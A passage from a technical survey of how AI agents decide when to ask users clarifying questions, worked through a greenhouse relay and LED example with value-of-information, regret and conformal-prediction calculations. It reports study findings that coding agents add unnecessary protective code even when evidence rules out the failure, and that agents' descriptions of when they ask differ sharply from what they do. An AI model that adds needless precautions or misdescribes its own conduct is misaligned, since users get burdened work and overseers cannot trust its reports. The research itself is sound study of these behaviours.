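EmbedGym, the simulator that Zhao and colleagues built, fills part of this gap. Its circuit solver can expose inverted polarity, so an agent could test the LED code on a simulated board of each kind. This weakens the objection that nobody can test the extra branches, at least for parts that the simulator models well. But the real board still has to run the right branch, and the firmware can't tell which voltage lights the LED. Someone has to look at the LED and choose the setting, so for this fact, supporting both cases adds code and only postpones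 the question.

### When designing around is the better choice

Designing around the unknown fact takes extra code, but that code can handle situations where asking would not be enough. An answer from the user describes one board at one time. If the firmware is going onto a thousand boards from two suppliers, the answer may be wrong for half of them. The state may also change after delivery. If a user adds a display next year, firmware that checks for one at every start-up will find it, whereas a "no" that the agent wrote into the code would be out of date. Sometimes nobody can answer, because the agent is working overnight or the LED is inside a sealed case.

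Designing around the unknown fact is much harder to justify for a single board with someone sitting next to it. The user gets extra code to read and maintain, most of which will never run. How much an answer has to improve the result to justify the interruption is a separate question, but for the heater's polarity, one look could remove the need for a branch, a setting and an explanation of the setting.

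Coding agents tend to write protective code they don't need. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, built 200 pairs of programming tasks that were identical except that one task in each pair included evidence that a precaution was unnecessary, for example by showing that some failure could not occur. Eight models took the precaution in 48.4% of runs without the evidence and still took it in 24.2% of runs with it. With the evidence, the rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5, and models that completed more tasks did not take fewer unnecessary precautions.

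The tasks closest to the greenhouse case are those in which the evidence ruled out a failure, making guards and fallbacks against it unnecessary. In those tasks, the evidence reduced the rate only from 39.2% to 30.2%. This suggests that getting an answer may not be enough to keep the code simple. A user could tell the agent which voltage turns the heater on and still get code that supports both.

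Tests rarely expose the problem, since 92.7% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution still passed. But when Luo and colleagues had 20 experienced developers rate successful runs on a five-point scale, runs with an unnecessary precaution averaged 2.58 and runs without one averaged 3.85. The developers would have accepted 38% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution as they were, compared with 78% of the others. These figures come from Python and Go projects, not firmware, and concern risks that the available evidence had already settled, so they are not a reason to avoid supporting both cases when the fact is still unknown and the boards do vary.

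### How current agents handle missing information

*AgentHabit*, from September 2026, gives the broadest picture of what agents do when they lack a fact. It profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, with a language model playing the user. Another model read each conversation, identified the first missing fact that could change the result, and put the agent's first response to it in one of five categories. For the greenhouse LED they would look like this:

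| Category | What the agent would do |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Ask which voltage lights the LED before writing the code for it |
| Proceeds and asks | Write the code for one voltage and ask whether it is right |
| Proceeds with flagged assumptions | Write the code and say that it assumed the high voltage |
| Proceeds with unflagged assumptions | Write the code as if it knew the voltage |
| Omits dependent content | Leave out the LED without asking or explaining |

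None of the categories covers designing around the unknown fact, although agents also do this. When a user wanted to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked about the device, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking.

The study compared behaviour with self-reports for 14 models. When information was missing, these models proceeded with flagged assumptions 35.5% of the time on average, but when asked what they typically do, they chose that category in 62.1% of their answers. The gap was much wider for the timing of questions. The models reported asking the user for input both before and after the first version of their work in 91.4% of answers, but did so in only 15.9% of the tasks. An agent's description of when it asks is therefore a poor guide to what it will do.

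The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models more often made them without telling the user. *AgentHabit* gives the example of a traveller without a car who discovers only after booking accommodation that the travel plan assumed one. Similarly, a user might not discover an unstated assumption in firmware until the heater comes on.

The tasks mostly involved subjects such as budgets, travel and lesson plans, where the missing fact is often the user's preference or circumstances. Only a few concerned devices, so the percentages may be quite different for firmware, where an agent can test some of its guesses and a wrong guess can cause damage.

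Instructions can change some of this behaviour. When the researchers told two Gemma models to ask the user for input both before and after the first version, the larger model's rate of doing so rose from 6.3% of conversations to 52.7%, and the smaller model's from 6.1% to 61.6%. Telling them to leave out whatever depended on a missing fact, without asking or explaining, had much less effect. The larger model's rate of doing this rose from 1.6% to 11.6%, and the smaller model's stayed at 1.6%. The study did not test an instruction to flag assumptions.

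## Deciding whether an answer is worth the question

The relay on the greenhouse board illustrates when a question is worth asking. It could be *active-low*, which means it switches on when its pin is at low voltage, or *active-high*, which means it switches on at high voltage. An agent that doesn't know which kind the user has can guess, write code that supports both, or ask.

Suppose the user has plugged in a lamp where the heater will go, so a wrong guess wastes time but damages nothing. The agent gives probability 0.7 to the relay being active-low, perhaps because most cheap relay boards it knows of are. A wrong guess costs 60 minutes of the user's time, because the user has to notice that the lamp does the opposite of what it should and find out why. Supporting both kinds costs 15 minutes, including the time the user later spends finding the right setting. A question costs 3 minutes.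 The average costs are then:

| Choice | If active-low (0.7) | If active-high (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess active-low | 0 | 60 | 18 |
| Guess active-high | 60 | 0 | 42 |
| Support both | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ask, if the reply is always right | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### The value of information

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* worked out what an answer is worth to someone making a decision. In Howard's example, a construction company bidding for a contract wants to know the lowest rival bid. The *value of information* is the difference between the result the company can expect if it learns the figure before bidding and the result if it doesn't. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), had already analysed the case in which whatever is spent getting information is subtracted from the result of the decision, as the 3 minutes are here.

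If C(a, s) is the cost of action a in state s, the value of asking a question is

value = minₐ E[C(a, s)] − Σ P(y) · minₐ E[C(a, s) | y]

where y runs over the possible replies and E is an average over the agent's belief. The first term is the expected cost of the best action without an answer. The second is the expected cost when the agent can choose a different action after each reply. The agent should ask when the value is greater than the question cost.

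Without an answer, the agent's best option is to support both kinds of relay, which takes 15 minutes. If the user's reply is always right, the agent writes the correct code and loses no time, so the answer is worth 15 minutes. Asking takes 3 minutes, which leaves a saving of 12. The answer's value depends on the agent's best alternative, not on the guess it thinks most likely. If supporting both kinds took only 2 minutes, the answer would be worth 2 minutes, and the agent shouldn't spend 3 minutes asking.

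An answer that cannot change the agent's action is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is. The controller's status LED blinks with equal time on and off, so the agent would write the same code whether the LED lights at the high voltage or the low one. The answer about the LED is therefore worth 0 minutes, while the answer about the relay is worth 15. If the agent asked first about whatever it was least sure of, it would still start with the LED. It gives the two voltages equal probability, which is an entropy of 0.69 nats, compared with 0.61 for the relay.

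If asking took no time or effort, a question couldn't have negative value, because the agent could ignore the reply. But asking does take time, and the agent can also lose time by believing a reply it should have doubted.

### When the reply may be wrong

Lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, compare an expert who is always correct to a clairvoyant. Users are not clairvoyants. They misread labels and look at the wrong part. Suppose the user's reply about the relay is correct with probability 0.95, whichever kind it is. The reply "active-low" then has probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, and Bayes' rule raises the agent's belief in active-low to 0.665 / 0.68, or about 0.98. The same steps give the rest of the table:

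| Accuracy | Reply | Probability of reply | Belief in active-low | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | "active-low" | 0.68 | 0.98 | write for active-low | 1.3 |
| 95% | "active-high" | 0.32 | 0.11 | write for active-high | 6.6 |
| 70% | "active-low" | 0.58 | 0.84 | write for active-low | 9.3 |
| 70% | "active-high" | 0.42 | 0.50 | support both | 15 |

At 95% accuracy, the average time spent after the reply is 3 minutes, so asking takes 6 minutes in total. That is still much better than supporting both kinds without asking.

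If the user's answers are 70% accurate, the reply "active-high" doesn't justify writing code for an active-high relay. The agent started with a 0.7 belief in active-low, so this reply only brings that belief down to 0.5. Guessing either way would then lose 30 minutes on average, so the agent should support both kinds, which takes 15. The reply "active-low" strengthens the agent's original belief enough to justify a guess, which loses 9.3 minutes on average. The average over both replies is 0.58 × 9.3 + 0.42 × 15 = 11.7 minutes, or 14.7 with the question, which is only 0.3 minutes better than not asking.

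At this accuracy, an agent that simply did what the user said would be wrong 30% of the time. It would lose 18 minutes on average, plus 3 for the question, which is worse than not asking. Given these times, the agent should act on an "active-high" reply only if the user's accuracy is above 87.5%. Below about 69%, asking saves less than the 3 minutes it takes, and below about 56% it saves nothing, because no reply would change the agent's best choice. For example, a reply from a user who is right 55% of the time shifts the agent's belief from 0.70 to 0.74 or 0.66, but supporting both kinds is the best choice at either figure.

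The agent rarely needs these numbers exactly. If the user is 95% accurate, asking remains the best choice until the question takes 12 minutes. If the user is 70% accurate, a small error could reverse the decision, but the mistake would do little harm because the two choices then take nearly the same time on average. An error in the 60-minute figure can matter more, and the agent may have little evidence for that figure.

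### Estimating the value with a language model

The agent has to estimate figures such as a probability of 0.7 or a loss of 60 minutes. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the language model do much of this. The model gives a probability to each possible state and predicts how a user in that state would answer each candidate question. It then re-estimates the probabilities for each possible reply. The system uses these to calculate how good the best action would be after each reply, and takes the average. It subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. All the questions are multiple choice or yes-or-no, which keeps the number of possible replies small.

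One of their tests is a version of Twenty Questions. In some games the agent has to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point. In others it starts from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient and has to identify one of 15 diseases, for 10 points. Dong and colleagues compared the rule with agents that asked a fixed number of questions, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. They tried nine settings for these alternatives and kept the best at each question cost. The scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, were:

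| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (fixed number) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The rule did best at the three lower costs without any tuning, which helps an agent on a new job because it has no earlier runs to tune on. At the highest cost, the rule did worse than not asking. An agent with correct probabilities shouldn't do worse on average, because it asks only when it expects the gain to exceed the question's cost. The model therefore probably overestimated what it would learn, though chance may have played a part. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

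A confidence threshold ends the questioning at the same level of confidence in both games, even though a correct answer about diseases earns ten times as many points. The value-of-information agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after the threshold method had stopped, with the same penalty per question, because a little more confidence was worth ten times as much there. For the same reason, an agent that is 90% sure of the polarity should guess if the part is an LED and ask if it is a heater.

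*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct the agent afterwards. It compares asking before acting with acting first and then being corrected. Suppose the user is watching the lamp and will say at once if it is inverted, so a wrong guess about the relay loses 5 minutes instead of 60. Guessing active-low then loses 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes on average, half the 3 minutes lost by asking. Asking about the relay becomes worthwhile only when a wrong guess loses more than 10 minutes.

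REVOIR made this adjustment in tests on ambiguous factual questions. When simulated users could correct its answers, it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than when they couldn't, while every other method needed more. On simulated household tasks, where the agent has to find out preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

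Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested the mistake of asking about the LED first. They built a version of REVOIR that chose questions by how much each would reduce uncertainty, and a second system that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. On the factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, when the agent's first answer was final, both systems gave about as many correct answers as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Letting the model reason for longer did not replace the calculation. At higher reasoning settings, the ordinary agents asked very few questions, apparently because they spent the extra effort composing an answer.

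Most of these tasks concern what the user wants, and language models played the users. The disease game is the most similar to finding a fault in a device because its hidden state is a physical condition. The models' probabilities were less reliable in that game. The same arithmetic applies to a relay, but a model that predicts preferences well may still misjudge how likely a wire is to be loose.

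### Choosing without probabilities

If the agent has no basis for the 0.7 probability, it can compare actions by *regret*, which is how much worse an action's result is than the best action's result in the same state. Guessing active-low has a regret of 0 if the relay is active-low and 60 if it is active-high. Guessing active-high has a regret of 60 if the relay is active-low and 0 if it is active-high. Supporting both kinds has a regret of 15 in either case. *Minimax regret* chooses the action whose worst regret is smallest, which here is supporting both.

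*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) scores a missing fact by minimax regret, an idea it credits to Savage (1951). The score is the smallest worst-case regret an agent can guarantee without knowing the fact, which is 15 minutes for the relay. It is also an upper bound on the value of information, because a perfect answer is worth the smallest *expected* regret, and an average can't be higher than the worst case. If the score is below the question cost, the agent can skip the question without estimating any probability. If it is above, asking may be worthwhile, but the agent needs probabilities to be sure. At a belief of 0.7, the answer is worth the full 15 minutes. If a datasheet had raised that belief to 0.99, the answer would be worth only 0.6 minutes.

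An agent using minimax regret would ignore such a datasheet. It would still spend 15 minutes supporting a relay that almost certainly isn't there, even though guessing would lose only 0.6 minutes on average.

Minimax regret also deals badly with replies that may be wrong. If the user is never wrong, asking has a regret of 3 minutes and is the best choice. If the user might be wrong and the agent doesn't estimate how likely that is, the worst case of asking is that the agent believes a false reply and loses 63 minutes. Minimax regret then rules out asking, even if the user is nearly always right. Using a rough estimate of the user's accuracy seems better.

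### What a question costs

The 3 minutes for the relay question have to include the user's effort, the interruption, and any delay while the agent waits. Effort is the easiest to estimate. Reading a label takes seconds on an open board, but longer if the user has to find a screwdriver to open a case. The interruption does more harm if the user was concentrating on something else.

The more time a question takes, the more uncertain the agent should be before asking it. If p is the probability that the relay is active-low, guessing active-low loses 60(1 − p) minutes on average and guessing active-high loses 60p. If the reply is reliable and the question takes 3 minutes, asking is best when p is between 0.05 and 0.95. If the user is deep in other work and the question takes 12 minutes, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.8. At 15 minutes or more, the agent has no reason to ask, because it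 can support both kinds of relay in 15 minutes.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) derives thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped schedule the meetings mentioned in it. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then did nothing if it was low, asked if it was in the middle, and opened the calendar if it was high. The threshold for opening the calendar was higher when the user was concentrating on another task, because an unwanted window would be more annoying, and lower when the user was in a hurry, because missing out on help would be worse.

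LookOut also waited before offering help, and waited longer after long messages, because Horvitz had measured how long people read before they were ready to schedule anything. If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut withdrew it.

To put a figure on an interruption, Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid being disturbed in various situations. The expected cost is

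expected cost of interruption = Σ P(Aⱼ | E) · u(D, Aⱼ)

where Aⱼ is a state of attention, such as focused work, a conversation or driving, E is the evidence about it from the keyboard, calendar, camera and microphone, and u(D, Aⱼ) is the price of interruption D in that state. For the relay question, suppose the user is free with probability 0.8, when answering would cost 2 minutes in all, and on a call with probability 0.2, when it would cost 7. The expected cost is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 minutes.

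How much a question disrupts the user depends on how it arrives. In an example from Horvitz and Apacible, a phone call was the most disruptive of six interruptions and a small silent notice on the screen was the least. But a silent notice may go unread for longer, so the agent may have to wait longer for an answer.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out how long to hold a message for someone who is busy. Their policy delivers the message when the person becomes free, or at a time limit t if that comes first. The expected cost of a limit t is

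W(t) = (c + f(t)) · g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(s) · f(s) ds

where c is the cost of interrupting a busy person, f(t) is the cost of delaying the message by t, and g(t) is the probability that the person is still busy after t. The first term covers the case in which the limit arrives and the message interrupts. The integral covers the cases in which the person becomes free earlier, when the only cost is the delay. If busy people become free at a constant rate λ, waiting a little longer pays as long as f′(t), the cost of each extra minute of delay, is less than λc.

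Achloptas and Horvitz recorded 4,803 busy spells among 113 people at Microsoft over three working days. The average spell lasted 43 seconds. At that rate, if an interruption loses the user 5 minutes, each minute the agent waits saves the user about 7 minutes on average. The agent should therefore wait until the user is free, even if the whole job has stopped and each minute of delay loses a minute of work. For someone whose busy spells average two hours, a minute of waiting saves only about 0.04 minutes, so the agent should interrupt at once if the job has stopped. If it has other work to do, the delay matters little and it can wait.

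The 43-second figure comes from office workers at their desks, using each person's own rules for what counted as busy, such as having a certain program open. Those rules would not show that a technician holding a probe in each hand is busy. The agent may be able to tell from the job, because it has often just asked the technician to hold the probes.

Questions probably also become more burdensome as they accumulate. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same burden and describe this as a simplification. A user who doesn't mind one trip to the greenhouse may well mind a fifth, so an agent that counts each question as a 3-minute burden will ask too many in a long session.

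It is safer for an agent to first rule out requests that could injure the user, and then compare only the others by the burden they place on the user. The relay's output terminals, for example, will carry mains voltage, and an agent might ask the user to open the cover and put a meter on them. It would be wrong to weigh a risk of electrocution against 12 minutes of saved work. Even if the agent gave injury a very large weight, it could still choose the dangerous request if it underestimated the chance of a shock. The user may be able to answer the same question by reading the relay's part number with the power disconnected.

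### Irreversible damage

The estimate that a wrong guess would lose 60 minutes was for a lamp. Suppose the user now connects the heater and puts seedlings in the greenhouse. If the agent is wrong about the relay's polarity, the heater could stay on all night and kill the plants, which are worth, say, 2,000 minutes of work. With the lamp, an agent that was 99% sure of the polarity should have guessed, because the expected loss was 0.6 minutes and a question takes 3. With the seedlings, the expected loss is 20 minutes, so the agent should ask.

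An expected-loss calculation can therefore account for irreversible damage if the agent includes the damage in the table. But the result is then sensitive to very small probabilities, and few agents can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. If the true chance of a wrong guess is 1% and the agent estimates 0.1%, it will calculate an expected loss of 2 minutes and skip the question.

One reply may also not be enough evidence. If the agent starts with a 0.7 probability that the relay is active-low, a reply of "active-low" from a user who is 95% accurate leaves a 2.2% chance that it is active-high. That risk was low enough to act on with the lamp, but with the seedlings it means an expected loss of 44 minutes, so the agent should get more evidence before it lets the heater run. Supporting both kinds of relay doesn't protect the plants either, because the setting has no safe default.

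The best remedy is usually to make the mistake reversible. If the user leaves the lamp connected for the first run with the new firmware, a wrong polarity will light the lamp when it should be dark, and the seedlings will be safe. This takes a few minutes and removes most of the risk, even if the agent's probability estimates are badly wrong.

When the agent can't make a mistake reversible, it should not count on a later correction. REVOIR's estimate for acting immediately includes the benefit of the user's correction, which is reasonable for a wrong answer in a conversation, but a correction that arrives after the plants have died can help only the next batch. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mention irreversible consequences in their introduction, but their calculation has no separate term for them. The agent can also wait until someone is available. If the user is asleep, waiting until morning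 to install the firmware may delay it by a few hours, while installing it now removes the chance to ask first.

### Facts that matter only together

So far, whether the low pin voltage turns the heater on has depended only on the relay. But most relays have two output contacts, and it also depends on which one the user wired. The heater runs when the relay is on if it is wired to the normally open contact, and when the relay is off if it is wired to the normally closed one. Suppose the agent doesn't know which contact the user wired and gives each a probability of 0.5. The lamp is back in place, and the costs are the same as before.

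If the agent asks only about the relay, the wiring still leaves an even chance that the low voltage turns the heater on. Guessing would waste 30 minutes on average, so the agent spends 15 minutes supporting both cases, as it would have done without asking. If it asks only about the contact, the probabilities are again 0.7 and 0.3, and supporting both cases is still the best choice. Either answer alone is therefore worth nothing, but with both the agent can write the correct code.

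| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Support both cases without asking | 15 |
| Ask about the relay, then support both | 18 |
| Ask about the contact, then support both | 18 |
| Ask about the relay and the contact | 6 |

An agent that judges these questions one at a time would ask neither and lose 9 minutes. Dong and colleagues' agent stops asking as soon as no single question is worth asking, so it would make this mistake unless one of its candidate questions asked about both facts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe their own one-step estimate as "myopic".

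This also happens in less artificial problems. In one of the planning tasks that Tang and colleagues use, an agent plans shared rides for two vehicles without knowing some of the day's rules. One of these rules limits each ride to 25 minutes. If the agent otherwise knows only what is in the records, this limit has a regret of 0, so asking about it looks pointless. Once the agent knows the other missing facts, the regret rises to 0.141, on a scale where 1 is a plan that can't work at all. Another rule, that one vehicle must be back by 10:00, has a regret that falls from 0.353 to 0.007 once the agent knows everything else.

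The second pattern is easier to deal with. If a part number and a photograph would each reveal the relay's polarity, each is worth 15 minutes alone, and the two together are still worth only 15. An agent that recalculates after every reply will drop the second request. Recalculating doesn't help with the relay and the contact, because the agent never asks the first question and so has no reply to prompt a recalculation.

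To find such pairs, the agent has to compare whole plans. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* does this with a decision tree for a faulty device that has two components. Each path through the tree is one possible course of the repair, with a total cost. On one path, the technician makes an observation for 5, repairs the first component for 10 without fixing the device, and then repairs the second for 20, for a total of 35. The calculation works backward from the ends of the paths, averaging where the outcome depends on chance and taking the lowest-cost option where the technician chooses. For the greenhouse, it would find the 6-minute plan because it continues past the first answer to what the agent could do with the second.

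Such trees grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 different sets of questions, even ignoring their order, so *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* goes on to a more practical method. An agent can sometimes avoid the search by asking about the result instead of its causes. It could hold the pin at the low voltage and ask whether the lamp is lit. One reply then covers both the relay and the contact and takes 3 minutes instead of 6, but it doesn't show which of the two is responsible if the lamp later behaves differently.

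## Using the model's own uncertainty as a signal to ask

The relay calculation used a 0.7 probability, a 60-minute loss and a question that took 3 minutes. A language model working on someone's greenhouse rarely has figures like these. Many researchers therefore use a simpler trigger and have the agent ask when the model seems unsure what to do.

### Reading uncertainty from a model

Suppose the agent has to decide whether the relay is active-low. It can state its confidence as a percentage, which takes almost no extra compute and works with any model. It can also list the options as A, B and C and read off the model's probability for each letter, although many commercial models don't expose these probabilities. Or it can write the code ten times and see how often the versions differ on this point, which takes ten times the compute.

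Two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing, so some methods group answers by meaning before counting disagreements. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that grouping is harder for actions than for ordinary text, since two different database queries may return the same result. Likewise, two different programs can drive the relay's pin identically.

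All of these measurements reflect what the model has learned, which may include nothing about this board. If most of the tutorials in its training data use active-low relays, the model may state 95% confidence, give the letter for active-low a probability of 0.95 and write the same code ten times. An agent can also look for doubt without a probability, by listing what must be true for an action to work and checking each item.

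Stated confidence also tends to be too high. Lin and colleagues gave an agent 300 questions that required looking up facts in several articles, and had it estimate at every step the probability that its final answer would be right. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent answered 71.7% correctly but overestimated this probability at every step, by an average of 24.5 percentage points early in a run and 60.8 points late in one, though the late figure comes from only 13 readings. With Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, the estimates were too low at the start of a run and too high by the end. An agent's confidence may therefore be least reliable when it has been stuck on a fault for a long time, which is probably when it would benefit most from asking.

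### KnowNo and conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person for clarification. KnowNo relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to turn unreliable confidence scores into a cutoff with a known error rate. In one example, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". Each option is labelled with a letter, and the model's probability for that letter serves as its confidence in the option.

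The same method could work for the relay if the agent had records of 100 earlier jobs in which it had to identify a relay and someone later confirmed the answer. It would use them as follows:

1. For each past job, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where n is the number of past jobs, ε is the error target and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100 jobs and a 10% target, k = ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91.
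3. On a new job, keep every option whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than that one. If the 91st smallest score is 0.8, options with a probability of 0.2 or more stay.
4. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the relay being active-low, 0.30 to active-high and 0.15 to latching, which means it changes state with each pulse. The first two options pass the cutoff, so the agent asks the user which is right. If the probabilities had been 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only active-low would have passed, and the agent would have written the code without asking.

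This procedure keeps the correct option on the list at least 90% of the time if the new job comes from the same source as the old ones. The new job's score is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 91 with a probability of at least 91/101, or about 90.1%. This probability is an average over the choice of past jobs as well as the new one. To get a more dependable cutoff from a single set, Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the target so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such sets.

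The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model gives the correct option a low probability more often, which loosens the cutoff and leads to more questions. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, the robot's plan was right 62% of the time. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of cases.

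*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) cites KnowNo as a way to limit the risk of failure when nothing can verify individual actions. An agent helping with a device is often in this position, but KnowNo assumes that the person answers correctly. That is reasonable when the question is which bowl they meant, but a user who has to inspect a relay may get it wrong. If the correct option is on the list 90% of the time and the user then picks it 95% of the time, the success rate could be as low as 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%.

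KnowNo also assumes that the language model's input correctly describes the objects around the robot, so it doesn't cover the hidden facts that a device agent faces. Its users clarify their instructions rather than report what they see. An earlier robot planner, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), did take scene descriptions from people, but it had no calibrated cutoff for when to ask. Ren and colleagues write that *Inner Monologue*'s approach needs careful prompting to stop the robot from asking for help too often.

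### Too many questions and too few

A planner can meet its target success rate and still ask badly. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, some involving safety hazards. The target success rate was 85%, where success means the correct action was among the options the planner kept. The paper compared KnowNo with its own planner, which looks up similar past tasks along with explanations of why certain actions were right.

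| Planner | Success | Unsure when the task was clear | Wrong when it was certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with a conformal cutoff | 87.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning without one | 96.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a point of its target, but it asked for help on half of the clear tasks. When it didn't ask, it was wrong about a third of the time. These results are consistent with its guarantee, which limits how often the correct answer is missing from its list of options across all tasks, including those where the planner asks. The planner performed best without the cutoff, but the guarantee no longer applied.

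KnowNo also asked poor questions. In 51% of cases, its list of options included one that didn't fit the instruction, such as an apple when someone had asked for a soda. If the question is about a device, a bad option can send the user looking for a part that isn't there.

An average across jobs can also hide a type of device that the agent usually gets wrong. Suppose 90 of every 100 jobs involve hobby boards, for which the list omits the correct option 3% of the time, and 10 involve industrial controllers, for which it omits the correct option 70% of the time. The overall error rate is 9.7%, which meets the 10% target. If the agent then moves to a site with only industrial controllers, the guarantee no longer applies because the new jobs don't resemble the old ones. The model's probabilities may not change enough for anyone to notice the problem.

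KnowNo's "option not listed here" gives some protection in unfamiliar situations, but only if the model assigns it enough probability. The microscope agent that failed to recognise a jammed motor already had an explanation that seemed to fit, so adding "something else" to its list might not have made it ask the user.

### The same doubt with different stakes

As in the disease game, a single confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent should instead compare the expected results of asking and of carrying on, but this requires estimating the downsides of each, which the confidence signal was meant to avoid.

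Setting a stricter error target for dangerous equipment requires a lot of data. With 100 past jobs and a 1% target, k = ⌈101 × 0.99⌉ = 100, so the cutoff comes from the job where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability. If that probability was 0.02, every option with a probability of at least 0.02 stays on the list, and the agent will ask about almost everything. With fewer than 99 past jobs, the method can meet a 1% target only by keeping every option. Few agents will have records of 99 similar heaters, so for rare and dangerous equipment it seems better to require an observation regardless of the model's confidence.

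### Doubt about the goal and doubt about the device

An agent may be unsure because the user's request is vague or because the next step is difficult, and a single confidence score combines the two. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, June 2026) separates them by prompting the agent for two numbers at each step. *Action confidence* is how likely the chosen action is to help, given the agent's understanding of the task. *Request uncertainty* is how much the user has left unspecified. It ranges from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one that is missing critical details. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the prompt requires the agent to ask for clarification.

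Matsnev tested this in a simulated shop and a text-based simulated household, after removing details from half of the tasks. "Put a mug on the desk", for example, might become "put a mug somewhere". Five models attempted 100 tasks in each setting with each of three methods. The two methods used for comparison ask for a single confidence score, and one of them keeps earlier scores in the agent's history. The table gives the average F1 across the five models, which here penalises both missed and unnecessary questions:

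| Method | Shop | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One score, kept in the history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores for action and request | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Separating the scores helped, but the results are still weak. Because half of the tasks were missing details, an agent that asked every time would have an F1 of about 0.67. The new method barely matched that in the household and fell well below it in the shop, where its decisions about whether to ask were correct 49% of the time on average. Performance also depended heavily on the model. In the shop, GLM-4.7 asked in 83% of the tasks that needed a question, while GPT-5.1 asked in 11%.

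Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household setting cut the rate at which GPT-5.1 asked questions on incomplete tasks from 48% to 4%. A number that a model writes in reply to a prompt has no fixed scale, so a cutoff that works for one model may keep another from asking.

Asking the agent for more scores may also distract it from its task. Across all the models and tests, including three standard benchmarks, average task success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. Chance may explain part of this small difference. But GPT-5.1's success on a set of simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%, and Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent had spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete.

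Another of Matsnev's tests suggests a simpler signal, the number of steps the agent has taken. In the household tasks, multiplying an agent's confidence scores over a run, with an adjustment for length, seemed to predict failure very well, but random numbers in place of the scores did about as well. Failed runs were longer, and the combined score mostly reflected the number of steps. An agent repairing a device could count its attempts directly and ask the user to look at the device after, say, three fixes with no visible effect.

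Neither of Matsnev's scores measures doubt about the device. If the user says "turn the heater on below 10 °C", the request is complete, so request uncertainty should be near 0. If the model believes that relays are usually active-low, its action confidence will be high. The agent therefore won't ask, even though it has no evidence about this relay. PROUR has a related gap because it sends questions about the world to its tools.

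Some robotics research treats uncertainty about the physical scene separately. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about what a robot sees from uncertainty about what it should do, and applies conformal prediction to the robot's visual confidence. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) is closer to the device problem. Its robot first deals with ambiguity in the command, then builds a decision tree of possible routes that branches on whether each uncertain obstacle is passable. It uses the tree to decide what to query. The robot's perception system supplies the obstacle probabilities. A firmware-writing agent with no camera has no equivalent source for the probability that a wire is loose.

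### Checking what an action depends on

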